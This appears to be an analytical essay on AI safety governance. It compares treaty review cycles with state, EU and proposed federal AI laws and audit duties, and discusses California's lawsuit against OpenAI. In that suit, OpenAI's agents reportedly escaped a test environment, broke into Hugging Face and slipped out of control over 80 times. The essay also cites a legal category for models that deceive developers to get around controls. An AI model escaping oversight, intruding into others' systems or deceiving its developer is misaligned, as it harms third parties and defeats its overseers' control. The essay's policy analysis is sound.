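Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country is expected to submit a new climate pledge every five years. Governments hold a joint stocktake every five years, starting in 2023, to inform the next pledges. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but countries write their own and face no penalty for a weak or late one.

Only about a dozen of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the February 2025 deadline for new climate pledges. By the end of September, 64 had submitted them. A pledge can also become weaker without appearing to. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This raised the emissions allowed in 2030 from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil reversed the effect in 2023. Anthropic's baseline for AI progress also changes,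 so anyone reviewing it should calculate whether the threshold has moved, even if its headline number is the same.

The UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, but 2.8°C under existing policies. Both figures are lower than most projections from 2015. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain some of the improvement, but it is unclear how much the pledge cycle contributed.

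### Why some systems tightened and others stalled

The ozone treaty addressed an easier problem than the Paris Agreement. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes became available, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered, so copying the treaty's procedure would not guarantee its results. The treaty's technical panel told governments which stricter limits industry could already meet. Similarly, a reviewer with access to several AI developers could report which safeguards already work at one of them, without revealing how they work.

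The consequences of delay also differ. When the EPA misses a review, the old limit stays in force, so anyone who prefers that limit benefits from waiting. A government that submits its Paris pledge late faces no direct penalty. A nuclear regulator that can make a plant's continued operation depend on a review gives the operator a strong reason to finish it on time. An AI developer would have a similar reason if it could not release a more capable model while a review was overdue.

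### What could run on a cycle of months

A complete nuclear-style review would be too slow to keep pace with AI. Even the EPA's shortened revision took about three years, during which AI capability would grow 512-fold if it doubled every four months. Much of that time went to federal rulemaking, which a company can avoid when changing its own policy. A developer would still save time by reviewing only the evidence that bears on the rule in question.

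The ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments would also work on a shorter timescale. A developer could tighten an existing threshold within days of a new test result and leave new kinds of risk for a longer review. The treaty uses the same short procedure to tighten or loosen limits, but a developer with commercial reasons to weaken its rules should have to go through the longer review to loosen them.

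Accident investigation is fast because the investigators are in place beforehand. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident in the United States, and it also studies near misses. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft. McCray and colleagues report that the board has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and that the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them. That figure measures changes in practice, not accidents prevented. A standing team for AI incidents could start work the same day if developers had already agreed to give it access.

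Frequent reviews also need a standing budget. American panels used to update human nutrition guidelines about every five years. After their core funding ended in 1995, they had to find sponsors for each review, and the regular schedule lapsed. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies.

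## What the law requires, and what follows a broken commitment

Reviews of American air-quality limits often ran years late, but a statute required them and people could sue over missed deadlines. AI safety frameworks in the United States had no comparable backing until California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act covers the largest models sold there.

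### Duties on developers

The European law works partly through a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter explains how a developer can meet its legal duties. A developer that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
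| Outside audit | None | None | No audit of the company, but outside model evaluations unless an exception applies |
| Review of the framework | Yearly | Yearly | At least yearly |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days; public summary if needed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
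| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

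Large developers must publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, models used only in-house, and the criteria that trigger an update. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions are similar to the redaction notices in METR's agreement with Anthropic, except that the company writes them about its own document.

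The California law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. The legislature doesn't have to follow the advice, but the department has to consider whether the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still covers the right models.

The European Code goes furthest on outside testing, but it allows two exceptions. A developer may skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none (the Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days). In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

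The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on a model that has barely changed, which is sensible when there are so few evaluators. However, the developer makes the comparison, and its evidence that the two models are equally safe comes from the kind of test an outsider would otherwise have checked. The second exception could become common if several companies want the same biology specialists in the same month.

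### Laws on auditors and audits

Three other state laws deal directly with auditing, and only the one in Illinois obliges a developer to have an audit.

| Law | Who is covered | What it provides | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Outside organisations that verify AI systems | A framework for checking systems against state law | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state registry, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity | Signed 9 September 2026 |
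| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit of whether the developer followed its own framework | Audits from 2028 |

The descriptions of the two Californian laws come from CIO Dive. Most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them unless they set another date, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by California Assembly staff, reserved the title "independent verification organization" for auditors whose expertise a state agency had recognised. California is therefore building a supply of approved auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois has created demand for auditors but relies on "generally accepted" standards that barely exist, so each state would benefit from the other's law.

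California nearly required audits as well. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves a draft under which large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the company's safety protocol and sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. California Assembly staff explained that the late start would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

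Legislators removed the duty before they passed the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made companies' assessments of in-house models confidential. Excluding contractors is unfortunate, because they may be the first to notice a lapse such as the missing bioweapons filters on Anthropic's contractor chats.

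### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It goes further than SB 53 on auditing, and OpenAI has since tied its agreements with outside evaluators to it. But the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that dropped its auditor would not be fined, though it would face criticism and perhaps the president's anger.

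Congress has several proposals but has not passed a law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers.

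In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Its duties vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations.

The dispute is mostly over Section 9(b), which would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a summary Trahan issued on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. That difference could determine whether Illinois ever holds its audits. SB 53 would also give way, since under its own terms it yields to any federal law that overrides it.

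Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a third approach in October. It would require developers to pass independent audits against federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Such an audit gives a company a much stronger reason to cooperate than a yearly report does. But Cantwell's document is only an outline, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) notes that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

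### How a statute makes a company's own promise binding

SB 53 contains few technical rules. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and makes failure to comply a violation. If a company commits in its framework to eight weeks of testing before each release but tests for only six, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, even though no statute requires eight weeks. The state gets a rule written by people who understand the system, and the company can update it without waiting for a legislature.

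Consumer law can have a similar effect. A company that tells the public it constantly monitors its models, but doesn't, may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, has long brought such cases over broken privacy promises. A signatory that advertised its compliance with the White House Accord while ignoring it might face the same accusation, even though the Accord is unenforceable.

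California's penalty is small compared with what a developer could gain. In the earlier example, skipping eight weeks of tests was worth $10 million. A single violation costs at most $1 million, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught. For the fines to exceed the gain, the state would need to prove more than ten violations at the full amount, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether eight skipped weeks count as one violation or 56 daily ones. The European maximum of at least €15 million would exceed the gain if detection were certain, but not if the chance of detection were 50%.

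SB 53 does even less about a company that rewrites its promise. A large developer has to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but it can apply the new text in the meantime. This disclosure is useful, although the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

### The incentive to promise less

If the state punishes companies for breaking promises, a cautious lawyer will advise making fewer of them. Suppose a developer is choosing between promising that staff will review monitoring alerts "every day" and promising that they will do so "regularly". It expects to miss five days a year through illness and software faults. If each missed day has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty, the precise promise costs it $500,000 a year on average, and the vague one costs almost nothing. Unless the precise wording earns at least that much in goodwill, the company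 will write "regularly", and the public will lose a promise that the company would have kept on 360 days of the year.

This example probably exaggerates the danger from SB 53. The law scales the penalty to the severity of the violation, so missing a day because of illness should bring a fine far below the maximum. Lawsuits and bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine does.

The complaint that Anthropic's document for legal requirements is weaker than its main policy is some evidence of the effect, although the company may also have separated the two for convenience. The main policy is still subject to some legal limits, because SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements in any document about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

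Supporters of these laws reply that requiring minimum contents stops a company from promising nothing. A framework that left out internal use of models would break SB 53 as soon as it was published. In Europe, the Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This probably explains why OpenAI took the subject up again after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

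The reply works better for the subjects a company must address than for the standards it must meet. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties, and a company could comply by writing that it consults outsiders when it considers this useful. Minimum contents would prevent more vagueness if they specified the form of a promise, such as a number, a date or a named decision-maker for each threshold. The company would still choose the number, but readers could compare it with other companies' numbers, and an auditor could check it.

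### After someone alleges a breach

Most known lapses have ended with a correction by the company, or with an argument over what the promise meant.

| Alleged lapse | Who raised it | The company's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, 2024 | Anthropic | The risk was minimal | Admitted |
| xAI missed its own May 2025 date for a final safety framework | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | It published the framework in August | Clear from the dates |
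| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information, 2025 | 60 British parliamentarians, citing the Seoul commitments | It had kept its commitments | Disputed |
| Anthropic reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, 2025 | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum | A later version of the policy applied | Disputed |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, 2026 | The Midas Project | The framework did not require them for this model | Disputed |

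As far as is publicly known, no court or regulator has found that any of these companies broke its framework. The two undisputed lapses both concern a date. The other three cases depend on what a passage means or which version applies, and both the critics and the companies can cite the text in support.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case was an early test of SB 53. OpenAI treated the model as having "high" cyber capability, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI answered that those protections applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An auditor could have determined whether the protections were in place, but deciding whether OpenAI was obliged to have them required an agreed reading of the framework.

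If a company doesn't correct a lapse and publicity has no effect, the next step is an official inquiry. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An inquiry lets officials demand documents, and opening one doesn't mean they have found a breach. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order against the conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, so a developer under inquiry could go years without paying anything beyond legal fees.

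State investigators depend heavily on what companies and their staff report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but defines such incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit this fourth category, and lawyers could dispute nearly all of its terms.

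The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who discovers that a promised test never happened is protected for telling the state but not, under this part of the law, for telling an outside evaluator such as METR. Adding evaluators to the list would be an easy improvement, and it matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed the researcher who dealt with METR.

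### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. It was the first suit by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI accepts that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have prevented this and whether it told the truth about its precautions.

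The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It claims that the company actually removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state treats that as evidence of poor monitoring.

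The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not given a full account of them. The state accuses the company of withholding that account from investigators too.

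The suit makes two claims, both under older law. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, although an unlawful-practice claim can be based on a breach of another statute.

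The deception claim is more relevant to safety commitments. If it succeeds, a developer's public assurances about testing will be enforceable in California wherever it publishes them, including in blog posts that no framework mentions. A nuisance ruling would matter more for conduct, because it could make a developer liable for dangerous testing even if it had promised nothing. Developers would then also have less reason to limit their promises.

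OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its continuing cooperation with the attorney general. The first point is a weak answer to the deception claim, because other companies' incidents don't show that OpenAI's own statements were true, though it may persuade people that the state is being unfair. It could also help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable. The later reports are a better argument about what a court should order now.

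The two sides also disagree about the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. At least one subpoena dates from October, less than seven weeks before the state sued. A thin first response to a broad demand is common in litigation and doesn't prove obstruction. Still, if a state with subpoena powers can't get a list of incidents in that time, evaluators who depend on an invitation have little chance of getting such a list from an unwilling company.

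Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. California courts can instead count a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, so a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. The order on testing would probably matter more than a fine near $400,000.

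No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reported on the case. Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter of 22 November, which Reuters covered in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but he announced no new step there. Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Those cases don't concern the company's safety framework, but they show how readily states use consumer law while AI statutes are new.

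### The case for requiring audits by law

A legal duty to undergo audits would stop developers from choosing whether anyone examines them. At present, a company with something to hide can decline. According to SB 53's findings, developers' voluntary reports are not all consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. If every developer had the same duty, a careful company would also no longer bear the cost and embarrassment of an audit while its rivals avoid both.

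Audits would make the other laws easier to enforce as well. SB 53 penalizes a developer that departs from its framework but doesn't require anyone to check for departures. It sets *F* in the deterrence condition, the cost of exposure, but leaves *p*, the chance of an examination, close to zero unless something goes publicly wrong. A yearly audit would give the attorney general evidence before an incident and could reduce the time spent arguing about subpoenas after one.

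Supporters of state laws add that somebody has to act while Congress does not. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made this argument in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which his office published when the governor signed the bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at the panel Keith reported on that states can try different approaches for Congress to build on. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

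The White House has opposed such efforts in at least one state. Fiefia's own bill would have required safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in Utah's Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. An audit at the second of the four proposed assurance levels would cost at least $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. One such audit seems affordable, but if five states each demanded a separate one, the same company would pay 1% of its revenue, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025%. Most of the burden would therefore come from duplicate audits, which states could avoid by accepting one another's.

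A heavier burden on smaller companies could entrench the largest ones. The revenue threshold in SB 53 protects start-ups, but a company growing past $500 million takes on all the extra duties at once and may have to compete with OpenAI and Google for the few available auditors. Raising the threshold would help such companies but leave a greater number of dangerous models unexamined. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

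Opponents also warn of a patchwork of conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He expects inconsistent rules to hurt small businesses most. This is a real problem for child safety laws, but the frontier laws conflict much less. California and New York cover similar companies and have the same 30-day rule for publishing changes. Where they differ, as on New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

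Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest protections the states have established. That would give companies a single standard without reducing those protections, though it may be harder to pass than a weaker bill. SB 53 already applies a limited version of this idea to incident reporting. California can let a developer comply with federal reporting rules instead if they are at least as strict.

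The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. A yearly audit against a company's own framework could be expensive and confirm only that the company filled in its forms. Detailed official criteria might be worse, because they could write today's tests into law just as new models make them obsolete. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* opposes prescriptive mandates and prefers voluntary standards from NIST, because NIST develops them with industry and keeps revising them.

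Cato's argument is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but it doesn't show that audits should be optional. A law could require companies to undergo audits and publish them, and leave the criteria to a standards body that revises them every six months. A voluntary standard, however well written, doesn't cover companies that decide not to use it.

The timing of a federal law could matter as much as its contents. If Congress cancelled the Illinois audits as soon as it passed a bill and gave federal agencies three years to design federal audits, no developer would have a legal duty to admit an auditor in the meantime. Congress could avoid that gap by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
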